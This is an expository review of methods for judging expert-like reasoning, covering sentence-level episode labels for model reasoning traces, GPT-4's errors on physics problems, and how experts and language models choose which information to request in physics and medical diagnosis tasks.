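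This is good agreement overall, but GPT-5's most common error is labelling Analyze sentences as Implement, and that distinction matters most for measuring early analysis. Of the 1,407 sentences that people labelled Analyze, GPT-5 labelled 225 (16%) as Implement. It made the opposite error on only 15 of 2,666 Implement sentences. GPT-4.1's errors between these two labels were almost balanced, with 101 in one direction and 102 in the other. In total, GPT-5 labelled 21% fewer sentences as Analyze than people did, and GPT-4.1 labelled 11% more. A tester who cares mainly about analysis might therefore prefer GPT-4.1, even though GPT-5 agrees with people slightly more often.

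A tester can also label traces without calling a large model for every sentence. *Learning to Stop without Learning to Stop* (2026) uses the ThinkARM labels to train a classifier that labels each sentence using only that sentence and the one before it. The paper uses the classifier to check a training method that shortens reasoning traces, and finds that the proportions of the episodes hardly change. A shorter trace therefore doesn't necessarily contain a smaller share of analysis.

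### Reasoning models and ordinary models

The SAT study mostly showed that the labels could work. In R1's traces, analysis often followed reading, implementation often followed planning, and exploration often led to analysis. The study covered only one model and 38 moderately difficult problems, so it couldn't show whether other models work the same way.

Li, Fan and colleagues gave 15 models 100 olympiad-level math problems from Omni-MATH. The 1,500 responses contained 410,991 sentences. Some were reasoning models, which write a long trace before answering, and others answered directly. The table gives the average percentage of tokens under the five most relevant labels for some of the models.

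| Model | Analyze | Plan | Implement | Explore | Verify | Tokens per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 30.8 | 5.7 | 36.4 | 9.2 | 10.2 | 9,250 |
| Qwen-3-32B (reasoning on) | 25.6 | 7.8 | 36.9 | 11.6 | 10.5 | 12,931 |
| Qwen-3-32B (reasoning off) | 13.0 | 6.8 | 65.8 | 1.0 | 3.4 | 2,649 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 22.8 | 13.6 | 45.6 | 0.9 | 3.4 | 700 |
| GPT-4o | 22.7 | 13.0 | 40.8 | 2.6 | 4.8 | 690 |

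Qwen-3-32B gives the cleanest comparison because the same model can run with its reasoning mode on or off. Switching reasoning on roughly doubles the share of analysis and nearly halves the share of calculation. Li, Fan and colleagues describe the general difference between non-reasoning and reasoning models as a move from doing to thinking.

But analysis and planning together make up about 36% of the output of R1, GPT-4o, and Qwen-2.5-32B, and only R1 is a reasoning model. A tester who looked only at this share could not tell R1 from GPT-4o. The main things the other two models lack are exploration and checking. R1 also writes far more analysis and planning in total, about 3,400 tokens per problem compared with about 250 for Qwen-2.5-32B.

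Models with hidden reasoning traces are harder to compare. For OpenAI's o3-mini, the researchers could label only the final response, which was 32% analysis. That percentage reflects how the model writes up a solution, and may reveal little about how it found one.

The order of the labels was fairly consistent across the reasoning models. Analysis and planning were most common early and gradually faded, calculation peaked in the middle, and checking increased towards the end. This is roughly the order that McDermott and Larkin described in people. But an average doesn't show when the first calculation came in each trace. A model could produce the same curve by calculating immediately and doing most of its analysis soon afterwards.

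The shares also depend heavily on the problems. On 50 grade-school word problems from the GSM8K benchmark, R1's share of analysis fell from 31% to 13%. Qwen-3-32B, with reasoning turned on, used 6% of its tokens for analysis and 56% for checking. Human experts also write little analysis on problems they find easy, so a low share on an easy problem isn't much evidence of plug-and-chug. Comparing models makes sense only when they solve the same problems.

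### Which patterns go with correct answers

Li, Fan and colleagues took 500 traces from five open reasoning models and used logistic regression to predict which ones had reached the right answer. The method gives each feature a weight, which is positive if the feature goes with correct answers and negative if it goes with wrong ones. The features included the trace's length, the share of each label and the number of times each label followed each of the others. They used the lasso, a version of the method that sets the weights of the least useful features to zero.

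The share of exploration had the largest negative weight, −0.54. Moving from exploration to monitoring (+0.41) or analysis (+0.31) was associated with correct answers, while moving straight from exploration to checking (−0.45) or an answer (−0.41) was associated with wrong ones. Models seem to do better when they stop to reconsider a tentative idea, though hard problems could cause both long exploration and wrong answers.

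The share of analysis received no weight. Moving directly from reading to calculating, the transition that looks most like plug-and-chug, had a small positive weight of 0.15.

This result doesn't show that analysis is useless. The regression didn't account for problem difficulty. Its weights also depend on which features it includes, so analysis may have lost its weight because the regression also included transitions that involve it. And a move from reading to calculating can happen anywhere in a trace, such as when a model looks up a given value halfway through. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that a tester can spot good solutions by how much analysis they contain.

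Planning is no better as a signal, partly because nearly all models do it, which puts its likelihood ratio close to 1. In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o mark 15,282 traces from 15 small open models for nine behaviours, including planning, which they defined as breaking the problem into explicit sub-steps. On two text benchmarks, one of competition mathematics and one of questions from 14 subjects, planning appeared in 87–91% of responses from reasoning models and 84–92% of responses from ordinary ones.

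### A score for the opening

None of these measures shows how much analysis comes before the calculation. The closest published measure is probably Dan and colleagues' test of whether a physics solution substitutes numbers early or late. A model grader gave each solution one of six labels. It could label a solution as symbolic derivation only if the solution named the governing law, then rearranged the symbols before substituting numbers. But a solver who picks a formula by its symbols can do all of this without thinking about the physical situation.

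Episode labels make a more direct score possible. The one here is an illustration, and nobody has validated it. It has two parts:

position = sentences before the first Implement sentence ÷ all sentences

analysis share = Analyze and Plan sentences before the first Implement sentence ÷ all sentences before it

Multiplying the two gives the early-analysis score, the fraction of the whole trace that consists of analysis or planning before any calculation. For real traces, counting tokens would be better, since sentences vary in length.

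Here are two invented traces for the 4-second version of the braking-car problem.

| Plug-and-chug trace | Expert-like trace |
|---|---|
| **Read:** The speed is 20 m/s, the deceleration is 4 m/s² and the time is 4 s. | **Read:** The car is moving at 20 m/s and brakes at 4 m/s². |
| **Implement:** x = 20 × 4 − ½ × 4 × 4². | **Analyze:** Brakes can't drive a car backwards, so it will stop and stay there. |
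| **Implement:** This gives 80 − 32 = 48. | **Analyze:** The formula therefore holds only until the car stops. |
| **Answer:** The car travels 48 m. | **Plan:** First I need to find when that happens. |
| | **Implement:** It stops after 20 ÷ 4 = 5 s. |
| | **Analyze:** It is still moving at 4 s, so the formula applies. |
| | **Implement:** x = 20 × 4 − ½ × 4 × 4² = 48. |
| | **Answer:** The car travels 48 m. |

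In the plug-and-chug trace, one of the four sentences comes before the first calculation, so the position is 25%. That sentence only restates the problem, so the analysis share and the score are both 0%. In the expert-like trace, four of the eight sentences come before the first calculation, and three of those are analysis or planning. The position is 50%, the analysis share is 75%, and the score is 38%. Both traces reach the right answer, but only the second trace's method would also work for the 10-second question.

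The score depends on where the first calculation is, so one wrong label can make it badly wrong. If a grader labeled the third sentence of the expert-like trace Implement, the score would drop from 38% to 13%. In the ThinkARM test, GPT-5 mislabeled 16% of Analyze sentences, 10% of Plan sentences and 5% of Read sentences as Implement. At those rates, if the errors are independent, it would have about a 40% chance of putting the first calculation too early in this trace. A simple program that looks for arithmetic with the problem's own numbers would probably find the first calculation more reliably.

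Checking at the end also lowers the score. If the expert-like trace continued with eight sentences of double-checking, its score would halve to 19%, even though its opening would be the same. This would matter in practice because Qwen-3-32B did a lot of checking on easy problems. Stopping the count at the first Answer sentence would mostly fix this.

A harder problem is that a calculation can be part of the analysis. A solver might read the question, write "20 ÷ 4 = 5" and remark that the car is still moving at 4 seconds. It would score zero even though it had checked the right thing. A low score is therefore a reason to look at a trace more closely, not proof of plug-and-chug.

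### Naming the physics without using it

A high early-analysis score can also mislead. GPT-4 is the clearest example, though an older one. In their 2023 test, Wang and colleagues saw that it tended to name the relevant concepts first, which would probably have earned it a good score. Yet it solved only 10 of the 16 problems that supplied all the data, and 2 of the 24 under-specified ones. Of its 28 failures, 14 came from a wrong model of the situation, 8 from poor assumptions about missing data, and 6 from calculation errors.

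One problem is about the Millennium Tower, a San Francisco skyscraper that was sinking. The building weighs 7 tons per square foot of its 20,000-square-foot base. It sits on a concrete slab 10 feet thick, which rests on 950 concrete piles, each 80 feet long and 14 inches square. The solver has to estimate how much force each pile must exert to stop the building from sinking.

GPT-4 wrote that it had to find the building's weight and divide it among the piles. It got 280 million pounds, divided by 950 and answered about 295,000 pounds per pile. The plan was sensible and the arithmetic was right, but its analysis left out the slab, which also rests on the piles, and the weight of the piles themselves, though the problem had described both parts. If the slab is as wide as the base and concrete weighs about 150 pounds per cubic foot, the slab adds about 32,000 pounds per pile and each pile weighs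 about 16,000. The total is then about 343,000 pounds, so GPT-4's answer was about 14% too low.

The floating duck problem is an even better example. A sea duck floats on salt water with about 20% of its body submerged. The question is how thick a layer of oil would have to be for the duck to drown. GPT-4 began with a good explanation of buoyancy, repeating the 20% figure and stating that the upward force on the submerged part equals the duck's weight. Then it asked for the duck's density, and when the researchers told it to make reasonable estimates, it chose 950 kg/m³.

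But the 20% figure already determines the density. A floating object that is one-fifth submerged has one-fifth the density of the water, so the duck's density is about 205 kg/m³. A duck of 950 kg/m³ would float with 93% of its body under water. GPT-4 stated both the principle and the fact it needed but didn't combine them.

GPT-4 could also get a problem right without using the information in it. One problem gave James Watt's measurements of a horse turning a mill wheel and asked for the conversion from horsepower to kilowatts. GPT-4 ignored the measurements and used the standard definition of horsepower. Its answer was correct, so the problem counted among the 10 solved.

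Asking GPT-4 to work step by step helped only a little. It solved three of the 28 problems it had failed before, but made a calculation error on one it had solved.

### Later models

Later models do much better on problems that include the data needed to solve them. Dan and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 solved 76% of a set of university physics problems, compared with a published figure of 44% for GPT-4-Turbo, a successor to GPT-4. Bralin gave o3-mini 408 textbook problems, five times each, and counted a problem as solved only if all five answers were right. It solved 384, or 94%.

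Results were similar on harder problems. In *Evaluating GPT- and Reasoning-based Large Language Models on Physics Olympiad Problems*, Tschisgale, Maus and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4o and o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, with students in the German Physics Olympiad. Both models outperformed the students on average, and o1-preview nearly always did better than GPT-4o. Many of the problems were not publicly available online, so the models probably had not seen most of them in training.

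All of these models are also old now, and current ones are stronger. But the problems in the later studies are successors to the 16 in the 2023 test that supplied the data needed to solve them, not to the 24 that didn't. A current model would probably solve more than 2 of those 24, but the later studies don't measure this.

Some of o3-mini's few errors still came from a poor model of the situation. In one problem, a particle moves counterclockwise around a circle at constant speed, and its acceleration points in perpendicular directions at two times less than one full turn apart. Perpendicular directions alone would allow either a quarter turn or three-quarters of a turn, but the two given directions fit only three-quarters of a turn counterclockwise. o3-mini's solution covered only the quarter turn. A quick sketch of the two directions would have shown the mistake.

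### Telling naming from using

The early-analysis score would miss this difference. Suppose the plug-and-chug trace for the braking car had three more sentences after the first:

- **Analyze:** This is a problem about motion with constant acceleration.
- **Analyze:** The equations of motion link distance, speed, acceleration and time.
- **Plan:** I will use x = vt − ½at².

Its score would rise from 0% to 43%, above the expert-like trace's 38%. The added sentences are true, but they would be just as true of any other car, and the solver would still answer 0 m to the 10-second question. The score can distinguish a solver that starts calculating at once from one that first writes something about the physics, but it can't show whether the solver used a principle to build a model of the case or only named it.

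Nyandwi and colleagues have some evidence that using the right principle matters more than having a plan. They studied models that handle images, and compared how often answers were correct with and without each of nine behaviours, among responses of similar complexity. One behaviour, which they call knowledge alignment, is using the appropriate facts or framework for the subject. Accuracy was 11 to 20 percentage points higher when the trace contained a plan, and 59 to 66 points higher when it showed knowledge alignment. Accuracy was almost the same whether or not the trace mentioned what was in an image, but 61 points higher when it described the image accurately.

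These differences are probably overstated. GPT-4o had access to the correct answer when it judged each trace, and it's easier to call a framework inappropriate when you know it led to the wrong answer. A fairer test would hide both the correct answer and the model's final answer from the grader.

The grader could also look for links between the opening and the rest of the solution. *What Makes Good Multilingual Reasoning?* (2026) has a model label what each sentence does and list the earlier sentences it depends on. The labels separate recalling a formula from computing with it, whereas the Schoenfeld guidebook counts recalling relevant theory as analysis.

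A tester could use labels like these to check whether the opening states something about the specific case that the problem didn't give, and whether a later step depends on it. In the expert-like trace, the solver opens by stating that the formula holds only until the car stops, then uses this to decide that the formula applies at 4 seconds. The padded trace would fail the first check because it contains nothing specific about the car. GPT-4's duck solution would fail the second because its density estimate didn't use the 20% it had just explained. Both checks cover only the written text, so a tester would need a separate test to find out whether these links reflect the computation behind the answer.

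## How experts choose what information to ask for

A solver can name a principle without understanding the situation, but asking for the right missing fact by rote is harder. In the problem of the dresser that must not tip over when a child climbs its drawers, a solver who pictures it pivoting on its front edge will ask how far the drawers slide out and how high the wall mount is, but not how wide the dresser is. A plug-and-chug solver can still pick a formula and ask for the values of its variables, but if the formula doesn't fit, some of those requests will probably look odd to a tester.

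An information request is any question, test order or data query that a solver uses to get information the problem didn't give. Most of the evidence on how experts choose their requests comes from interviews with scientists and engineers and from much older research on medical diagnosis.

### The decisions behind a request

Argenta Price and colleagues, in *A Detailed Characterization of the Expert Problem-Solving Process in Science and Engineering* (2020), interviewed 52 experts, including doctors, about how each had solved a real problem from their work. From the interviews, the researchers compiled a list of 29 decisions, which an expert could either state outright or imply by choosing one action over another. On average, each of the 31 interviews they coded contained about 25 of these decisions, or 85% of the list. The order of the decisions varied so much that the researchers found no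 standard sequence.

At least seven of the decisions concern information. In a chapter on assessment for the OECD, Wieman and Price illustrate them with an ecologist who wanted to know whether animal migration is changing and set out to combine the published studies.

| Decision | The ecologist's version |
|---|---|
| Which features and information matter? | Which environmental factors should I analyse? |
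| What information is needed? | Which publications do I need? |
| How will I get it? | How will I analyse them to answer my questions? |
| How believable is it? | Should I take the papers' conclusions at face value? |
| How does it compare with predictions? | Do the results fit my mental model? |
| Are there anomalies? | Is there anything that doesn't fit? |
| Is more needed? | Do I need more data, or more statistics? |

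The experts made these decisions using simplified mental models, which linked the main features of a problem through some mechanism and so allowed predictions. In one ecological model, animals with plenty of food multiply until they use it up or predators catch more of them. An ecologist who uses that model and sees a population shrinking knows to ask about food and predators. Physics teachers mean something similar by building a model of the situation first, but here the solver also uses the model to identify what information is missing.

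The interviews are limited evidence about expertise. People describing a finished project may make it sound more deliberate than it was. Price and colleagues recorded that people made a choice, but not whether it was a good one, and they interviewed no beginners. Beginners also have to decide what information to get, so making that decision may not distinguish experts from them. Wieman and Price think expertise lies in how well people make the decisions, and that a tester can't measure this separately from knowledge of the subject.

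Fritz and Wieman (2019), in *Exploring Expert Reasoning through an Optics Assessment*, studied how well seven students decided what to measure. They gave the students drawings of light passing through a closed box and forming an image on a screen, and asked them to work out which lenses were in the box and where. The drawings were on graph paper with no distances marked, so the students had to choose which measurements to make.

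All seven students saw that the problem involved lenses, wrote down the standard equation and sketched the light rays. But three also measured the distance from the spotlight to the object it lit, which they didn't need. The three students who went straight to equations had trouble later when they tried to narrow down the possible solutions. Only two students found suitable solutions for all three boxes, and only those two showed every skill on Fritz and Wieman's list of skills that distinguished the students, including collecting only the necessary measurements. Since Fritz and Wieman drew up the list by watching these same seven students, it still needs testing on others.

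### A test with gaps in it

Ordinary tests rarely let solvers choose their information. Wieman and Price's example is a unit on running in hot weather from PISA, the OECD's international test for 15-year-olds. Students use a simulation, but the question tells them to look at how air temperature affects body temperature and even sets how many results to collect. By Wieman and Price's count, the unit's designers have already made seven of the 29 decisions for students, including what information is needed. The unit mostly tests whether students can vary one thing at a time and read the results.

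Wieman and Price would instead ask in which conditions running is dangerous, and why. They would then ask which variables might matter and what a runner would need to find out on a particular day. Their template for such tests works roughly as follows:

1. Describe a realistic situation, including some irrelevant information and leaving out some that the solver needs.
2. Ask broad questions, such as what information the solver wants and why.
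3. Supply new information, in some cases only what the solver requested.
4. Ask the solver to interpret it and to reconsider earlier decisions.

Solvers can't go back and change their answers, since later questions might give away what they should have asked for earlier.

A solver who misses something important at the second step could get stuck for the rest of the test. The template therefore has "rescue points", where a later question names an important feature or supplies the missing information. In the running example, a student who never mentioned sweat would be asked whether sweating matters. Rescue points also separate students who think of a factor themselves from those who recognise it only when someone points it out, and from those who don't recognise it at all.

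Scoring takes into account whether solvers made a decision before a question prompted them, and whether they used the right reasoning and relevant information, prompted or not. For the dresser, a solver who asks unprompted how far the drawers slide out would score highest. One who explains why it matters only after being asked about the drawers would get some credit.

Scoring unprompted decisions separately makes sense because beginners can often do more when told to. *Assessing student written problem solutions*, a paper on grading physics, says novices may do a basic qualitative analysis when required but usually don't do one spontaneously. Teaching can make prompted and unprompted decisions harder to tell apart. In *An equitable and effective approach to introductory mechanics* (2021), students used a template based on the experts' decisions in class, in homework and in exams. A completed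 step on the template could show good judgement or just that the student filled it in.

For university-level tests, Wieman and Price get the right answers from experts with PhDs in the subject, and they consider a question unsuitable if the experts' answers aren't consistent. That makes scoring fairer, but it may remove some of the more interesting decisions, since specialists can reasonably disagree about what to find out first.

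In *Assessing problem-solving in science and engineering programs*, Burkholder, Price and colleagues present the template as a way for universities to back up their claim to teach problem solving. Some evidence suggests that the underlying decisions matter for students as well as experts. Wieman and Price cite a 2020 study by Burkholder and colleagues in which first-year physics students' solutions were more often correct when they followed the decisions more closely. In a second course, though, the relationship depended on the type and difficulty of the problem. This research covers the decisions as a whole, so it doesn't show how much good information requests contribute.

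### Watching people collect data

Simulations let researchers watch what people do to get information instead of asking them what they would do. In one that Wieman's group has used, students have to identify a circuit hidden behind a black square by connecting components and meters to its four terminals. In another, they have to find the weight of a package with a balance beam and bricks.

In *Can Crowdsourcing Platforms Be Useful for Educational Research?*, Wang, Chen and Wieman (2024) describe the weighing task. Students have 15 trials, in which they can put bricks weighing 5, 10 and 20 kg at marked places on the beam. The designers chose a weight that no single brick can balance. Wang et al. contrast problems like this with those that suit plug-and-chug, because the solver must decide which data to collect before any formula is useful.

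An expert-like solver begins with one brick opposite the gift to get a rough range, then adds a second brick to close in on the answer. Suppose the gift weighs 55 kg and the marks are evenly spaced, numbered outwards from the middle. The beam balances when weight times distance is the same on both sides. With the gift at mark 1, a good sequence might be:

| Bricks on the other side | Result | What it shows |
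|---|---|---|
| 20 kg at mark 1 | Gift side drops | More than 20 kg |
| 20 kg at mark 2 | Gift side drops | More than 40 kg |
| 20 kg at mark 3 | Brick side drops | Less than 60 kg |
| 20 kg at mark 2, 5 kg at mark 3 | Balances | 40 + 15 = 55 kg |

Every trial the solver makes rules out some possible weights for the gift. After the first trial, the solver would learn nothing from trying the 10 kg brick at mark 1, because they already know the gift weighs more than 20 kg.

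The researchers count a trial as simple if it uses no more than three objects, including the gift. They take a large share of more complicated trials as a sign of trial and error. They also look at how long a student waits after each trial. A pause of under 10 seconds is mostly time spent watching the beam move. A pause of 10 seconds to three minutes suggests that the student is recording or thinking about the result, and a longer one suggests that the student is distracted.

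According to Wieman and Price, students who paused after getting new information did better than those who quickly tried something else. This fits the idea that experts compare new data with what they expected. But more able students might pause more and succeed more without the pauses helping. Tenison and Arslan, who study pauses in science tasks at the Educational Testing Service, also point out that pauses can include planning, reasoning and mind-wandering. The time limits can separate these only roughly.

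The researchers could identify only a few of the decisions from keystrokes, but many more when students thought aloud while using the same simulations. In the hidden-circuit interviews, students' success varied widely and matched how well they made most of the decisions on the list. Wieman and Price prefer the written test for now, although simulations show when people change their approach. For example, some students begin with uninformative tests of the circuit and later switch to better ones.

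Counting actions works badly. *From Experience to Explanation* examined the logs of 1,515 school students who used a wildfire simulation and then answered questions about it. How well the students set up their experiments predicted the quality of their written explanations, but the number of simulations they ran and how much they varied the settings did not.

### Doctors and their hypotheses

Researchers have studied information requests longest in medicine, because patients rarely arrive with all the relevant facts written down. In the 1970s, Arthur Elstein and colleagues studied how doctors reach a diagnosis. The review *Using the Chief Complaint Driven Medical History* (Nierenberg, Jennings and Nair, 2020) reports that Elstein's group found that both experts and beginners form a few hypotheses early and use them to interpret what they find. This is called hypothetico-deductive reasoning.

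Forming hypotheses early is therefore a poor sign of expertise, much as early qualitative analysis was in the physics protocols. Elstein and Alan Schwartz later concluded that accuracy depended less on a doctor's strategy than on mastery of medical content. Experts and novices may follow the same steps, but experts have better hypotheses.

Experts' knowledge can show in the questions they ask. In a simulated diagnosis test more than 60 years ago, experienced clinicians asked more useful questions than junior students. One explanation is that experts store easily confused diseases together in memory, along with the few findings that distinguish them. For example, a doctor considering a blood clot in the lung as the cause of a patient's chest pain might ask early on about previous clots or cancer. A student following the traditional order would collect every detail of the pain before asking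 about the patient's medical history.

Experts may also need less information. In *Assessment of a Simulated Case-Based Measurement of Physician Diagnostic Performance*, Chatterjee, Desai and colleagues (2019) analysed 11,023 attempts at 170 online cases by 1,738 people. Each case revealed its findings step by step, and users could revise a ranked list of possible diagnoses at each step. Accuracy was based on how high the correct diagnosis ranked on the final list, and efficiency on how few findings the user had seen when they first listed it. Both scores are percentiles that compare people who attempted the same case.

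| Group | Accuracy | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Attending physicians (fully trained) | 76.9 | 71.9 |
| Residents (training in a specialty) | 76.8 | 67.0 |
| Interns (newly qualified) | 74.7 | 66.9 |
| Medical students | 68.8 | 66.5 |

The attending physicians and residents were almost equally accurate, but the attending physicians were clearly more efficient. A process measure therefore showed a difference in experience that was not visible in the final diagnoses. Efficiency hardly differed among the other three groups, even though the students were much less accurate than the residents.

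But the cases supplied their findings in advance, so the study measured how early people thought of the right diagnosis, not how well they chose what to ask. Someone who lists a dozen diseases at the start is also more likely to include the right one and get a high efficiency score. A single case is also a poor measure of a person's skill. Even averaged over ten cases, a score combining accuracy and efficiency had a reliability of only 0.38 to 0.67, where 1 would be perfect.

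### When more information goes with success

Other studies make it harder to equate expertise with asking for little information. *The clinically excellent primary care physician* (Lee, Wright and Wolfe, 2016) describes two whose findings seem to conflict. In one, medical students, residents and experienced internists assessed the same seven patients. Those who reached the right diagnosis tended to start with a longer list of possibilities, then eliminate the very unlikely ones as they learned more. In the other, 21 primary care doctors worked through 10 written cases, and the most skilled often got the diagnosis right with less data than the rest.

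These results are compatible because a doctor can consider many diseases at first and still need only a few well-chosen facts to rule most of them out. Starting with a short list would save questions but could easily leave out the correct disease. Nierenberg and colleagues cite evidence that having the right disease on the initial list matters most in whether a doctor eventually finds it.

Thoroughness also helps, at least in asking for relevant information. *Diagnosing virtual patients* reviews a study in which actors played patients and recorded which items on a checklist the doctors asked about. Doctors who covered more of the checklist were slightly more accurate. A study using computer-simulated patients found a stronger link between accuracy and the quality of the evidence people collected. Neither result means that any extra question is useful, since someone had already decided which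 questions belonged on the list.

The link was weaker when researchers only counted findings. In *Insights into diagnostic errors in endocrinology*, doctors looked at a median of five technical findings, such as test results, in the cases they solved and four in the cases they got wrong, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. They did spend more time on those findings in the solved cases, about 250 seconds compared with 199, which resembles the pauses in the weighing task.

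Counting only the relevant information people look at can still give a misleading measure of their expertise. *Expertise in clinical pathology* (Jaarsma, Jarodzka and colleagues, 2015) recorded 13 pathologists, 12 residents and 13 medical students examining seven tissue samples with a virtual microscope. Another pathologist had marked the areas crucial to each diagnosis. The pathologists in the study moved around less than the others and visited fewer of these areas, while the residents visited more. Ranking people by how much relevant tissue they looked at would therefore put the residents above the pathologists.

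Asking for too much information also causes problems. *Using Virtual Patients to Explore the Clinical Reasoning Skills of Medical Students* quotes a student who admitted asking "everything just in case". Asking everything takes time and can produce false alarms, as *Assisting the Learning of Clinical Reasoning by Veterinary Medical Learners* warns. If a healthy patient has 20 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The paper recommends that students move from routinely collecting everything to collecting what they need to test their hypotheses.

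### What "selective" should mean

These findings make more sense if being selective means asking questions that discriminate between live hypotheses, the explanations that the solver still has reason to consider. A request discriminates if the hypotheses predict different answers to it. For a patient who might have either a heart attack or a clot in the lung, asking about breathlessness doesn't help much, because both can cause it. A history of clots makes the second more likely. (Information theory has a formula for how much a question is expected to reduce uncertainty, called information gain.)

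By this standard, a solver can ask many questions and still be selective. A yes-or-no question can at best halve a list of equally likely hypotheses, so a doctor needs at least three questions to separate eight of them but may need only one to separate two.

The definition also covers problems that are only missing a number. In these, the hypotheses are the values the answer could still have. In the skateboarder problem, asking for the height of the rail helps narrow down her landing speed. Asking for her mass doesn't help if air resistance is negligible, because mass cancels out of the energy equation.

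Whether a request is useful therefore depends on what the solver already knows, and scoring requests only by what experts usually ask for doesn't take this into account. *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially* rates each of 30 available tests by the percentage of experts who ordered it in an earlier study, before they knew the diagnosis. It counts the number of tests separately from their ratings, so a long list of good tests can be distinguished from a long list of poor ones. But a test that 90% of experts ordered keeps its high rating even if an earlier result provided the same information. Experts may also order some tests out of habit.

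A tester also needs to notice useful requests that a solver didn't make. *Diagnostic errors by medical students* describes a case of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, that students could solve only by looking at the echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan of the heart. A student might skip the scan because they didn't know which test was needed, didn't see its importance in this case, or never considered a disease for which it was relevant. A record of test orders would look the same in all three situations. Asking for a ranked list of diagnoses at each step, as the online cases did, would at least identify the third, because a student who hadn't listed myocarditis had no particular reason to order the scan.

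## Scoring the information a model asks for

To see which questions a model asks, a tester can hold back most of a case and release each fact only when the model requests it. The exchange runs like this:

1. The model reads a short opening, such as a patient's age and main symptom.
2. It requests an item, such as a blood test or a detail of the patient's history.
3. A gatekeeper, usually a program built on another language model, looks up the item in the full case and releases it or refuses.
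4. The model either makes another request or commits to an answer.

The log shows what the model asked for, in what order and when it stopped, even if the model produced no reasoning trace.

### What the gatekeeper gives away

Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, turned 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine into exchanges of this kind. Their gatekeeper, OpenAI's o4-mini, had the whole case, including the diagnosis. It followed rules that doctors had helped write, giving test results without interpreting them and refusing vague requests.

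At first, the gatekeeper answered "Not Available" when solvers requested a test that wasn't in the published case. This hinted to solvers that they were departing from the original doctors' approach and discouraged reasonable alternatives. Nori and colleagues therefore had the gatekeeper invent a plausible result that fitted the rest of the case. Doctors reviewed 508 of its responses and flagged eight as possible problems, but concluded that none gave away the diagnosis.

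Chiu, Pitis and van der Schaar (2025) based the test in *Simulating Viva Voce Examinations to Evaluate Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* on the oral exams that medical students take. Their gatekeeper returns normal values for common tests that the case doesn't mention, but still answers "not available" for rarer ones, so it may give the same kind of hint.

A gatekeeper can also make a sensible request look bad by wrongly refusing it. In OncoRounds, the blood cancer test from *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues, 2026), a Qwen model asked for fibrinogen, a clotting protein. The gatekeeper replied that it had already provided the coagulation results, but these covered only two other measures of clotting. A tester should read a sample of the refused requests before counting them against a model.

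### Precision and recall

The simplest scores compare a model's requests with a list of items that experts consider relevant:

precision = relevant items requested ÷ all items requested

recall = relevant items requested ÷ all relevant items

Suppose the experts' list for a case has six items.

| | Items requested | Relevant ones | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10 | 5 | 50% | 83% |
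| Model B | 3 | 3 | 100% | 50% |

Model A wasted half its requests but missed only one relevant item. Model B wasted none but missed three. B's scores don't show whether it worked efficiently or stopped too soon. It worked efficiently if the three items it requested were enough to settle the diagnosis, since the other three were then redundant. It stopped too soon if one of the missing items would have pointed to a different disease.

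The list used for scoring can also leave out reasonable requests. Chiu and colleagues found that models often ordered routine blood tests that the published cases didn't mention. This probably lowered the models' precision, though many doctors would order the same tests. The models also ordered some very specialised tests, such as genetic ones, which are harder to defend.

Braitsch and colleagues define "request precision" as the share of requests that the gatekeeper could match to an available item and release. It was 59%. A request for an available test counts as precise even if the test is irrelevant, so this figure isn't comparable with the precision in the oral-exam study.

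### Expected information gain

Another approach is to score each request by how much its answer should reduce the solver's uncertainty. Cooper, Wadhawan and colleagues (2025), in *The Curious Language Model*, use the standard formula:

expected information gain = entropy now − average entropy after the answer

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. For n equally likely possibilities it is log₂ n, so four possibilities have 2 bits of entropy and two have 1 bit.

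In an example adapted from Marozzo and Liò's *LLM-as-an-Investigator* (2026), a water pump won't start. Suppose it has one of four equally likely faults: a tripped breaker, a broken pressure switch, a worn-out starting capacitor or a jammed rotor. The motor stays silent if the fault is in the breaker or switch, because no power reaches it, but hums without turning if the fault is in the capacitor or rotor.

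| Question | What the answer leaves | Average entropy afterwards | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the motor hum? | Two faults, whatever the answer | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Does the rotor turn freely by hand? | One fault (¼ of the time) or three (¾) | ¼ × 0 + ¾ × 1.58 = 1.19 bits | 0.81 bits |
| Is any water coming out? | All four, because the answer is always no | 2 bits | 0 bits |

A solver who always splits the remaining faults evenly finds the right one in two questions. Checking the faults one at a time takes 2.25 questions on average and sometimes three.

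A question about a single fault isn't always worse, though. If the capacitor had a 50% chance of being at fault, asking a question that settled this would provide one bit of information, the most any yes-or-no question can. An expert who asks something very specific early on may already have a good idea of what is wrong.

Cooper and colleagues' method, CuriosiTree, uses information gain to choose a model's next step. The model lists its most likely diagnoses and proposes 20 possible actions, including questions to the patient and laboratory tests. It then simulates results for each action and checks how many diagnoses they would rule out. CuriosiTree picks the action with the highest information gain minus a penalty for cost. As a check, the researchers scored four questions, from one about the best brand of barbecue to "What brings you into the clinic today?", and the ranking broadly matched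 human intuition.

They tested the method with Llama 3.1 70B, an older open model. On simulated patients with lupus, it reached the right diagnosis more often and more cheaply than choosing actions at random or letting the model rate each action's value directly. When the model rated the actions itself, it mostly chose to think more rather than gather information. Marozzo and Liò describe two other systems, BED-LLM and MedClarify, that also choose questions by expected information gain.

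CuriosiTree assumes that the true diagnosis is among the model's candidates. This assumption matters even more if a tester uses the same calculation to score a model. If a model is wrongly certain of its diagnosis, the expected gain from another question is zero under its own probabilities, so stopping looks like the right decision. To detect premature closure (settling on an answer before checking it adequately), the tester needs probabilities from another source, such as experts' estimates or the frequency of each fault in past cases.

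### Cost

Nori and colleagues also score requests by price. They charge $300 for each visit to the doctor and price the tests using a large American health system's 2023 price list. Any number of questions in a row counts as one visit, which ends when the solver orders a test. Ten consecutive questions cost $300, but the same ten with a test in the middle cost $600 plus the price of the test.

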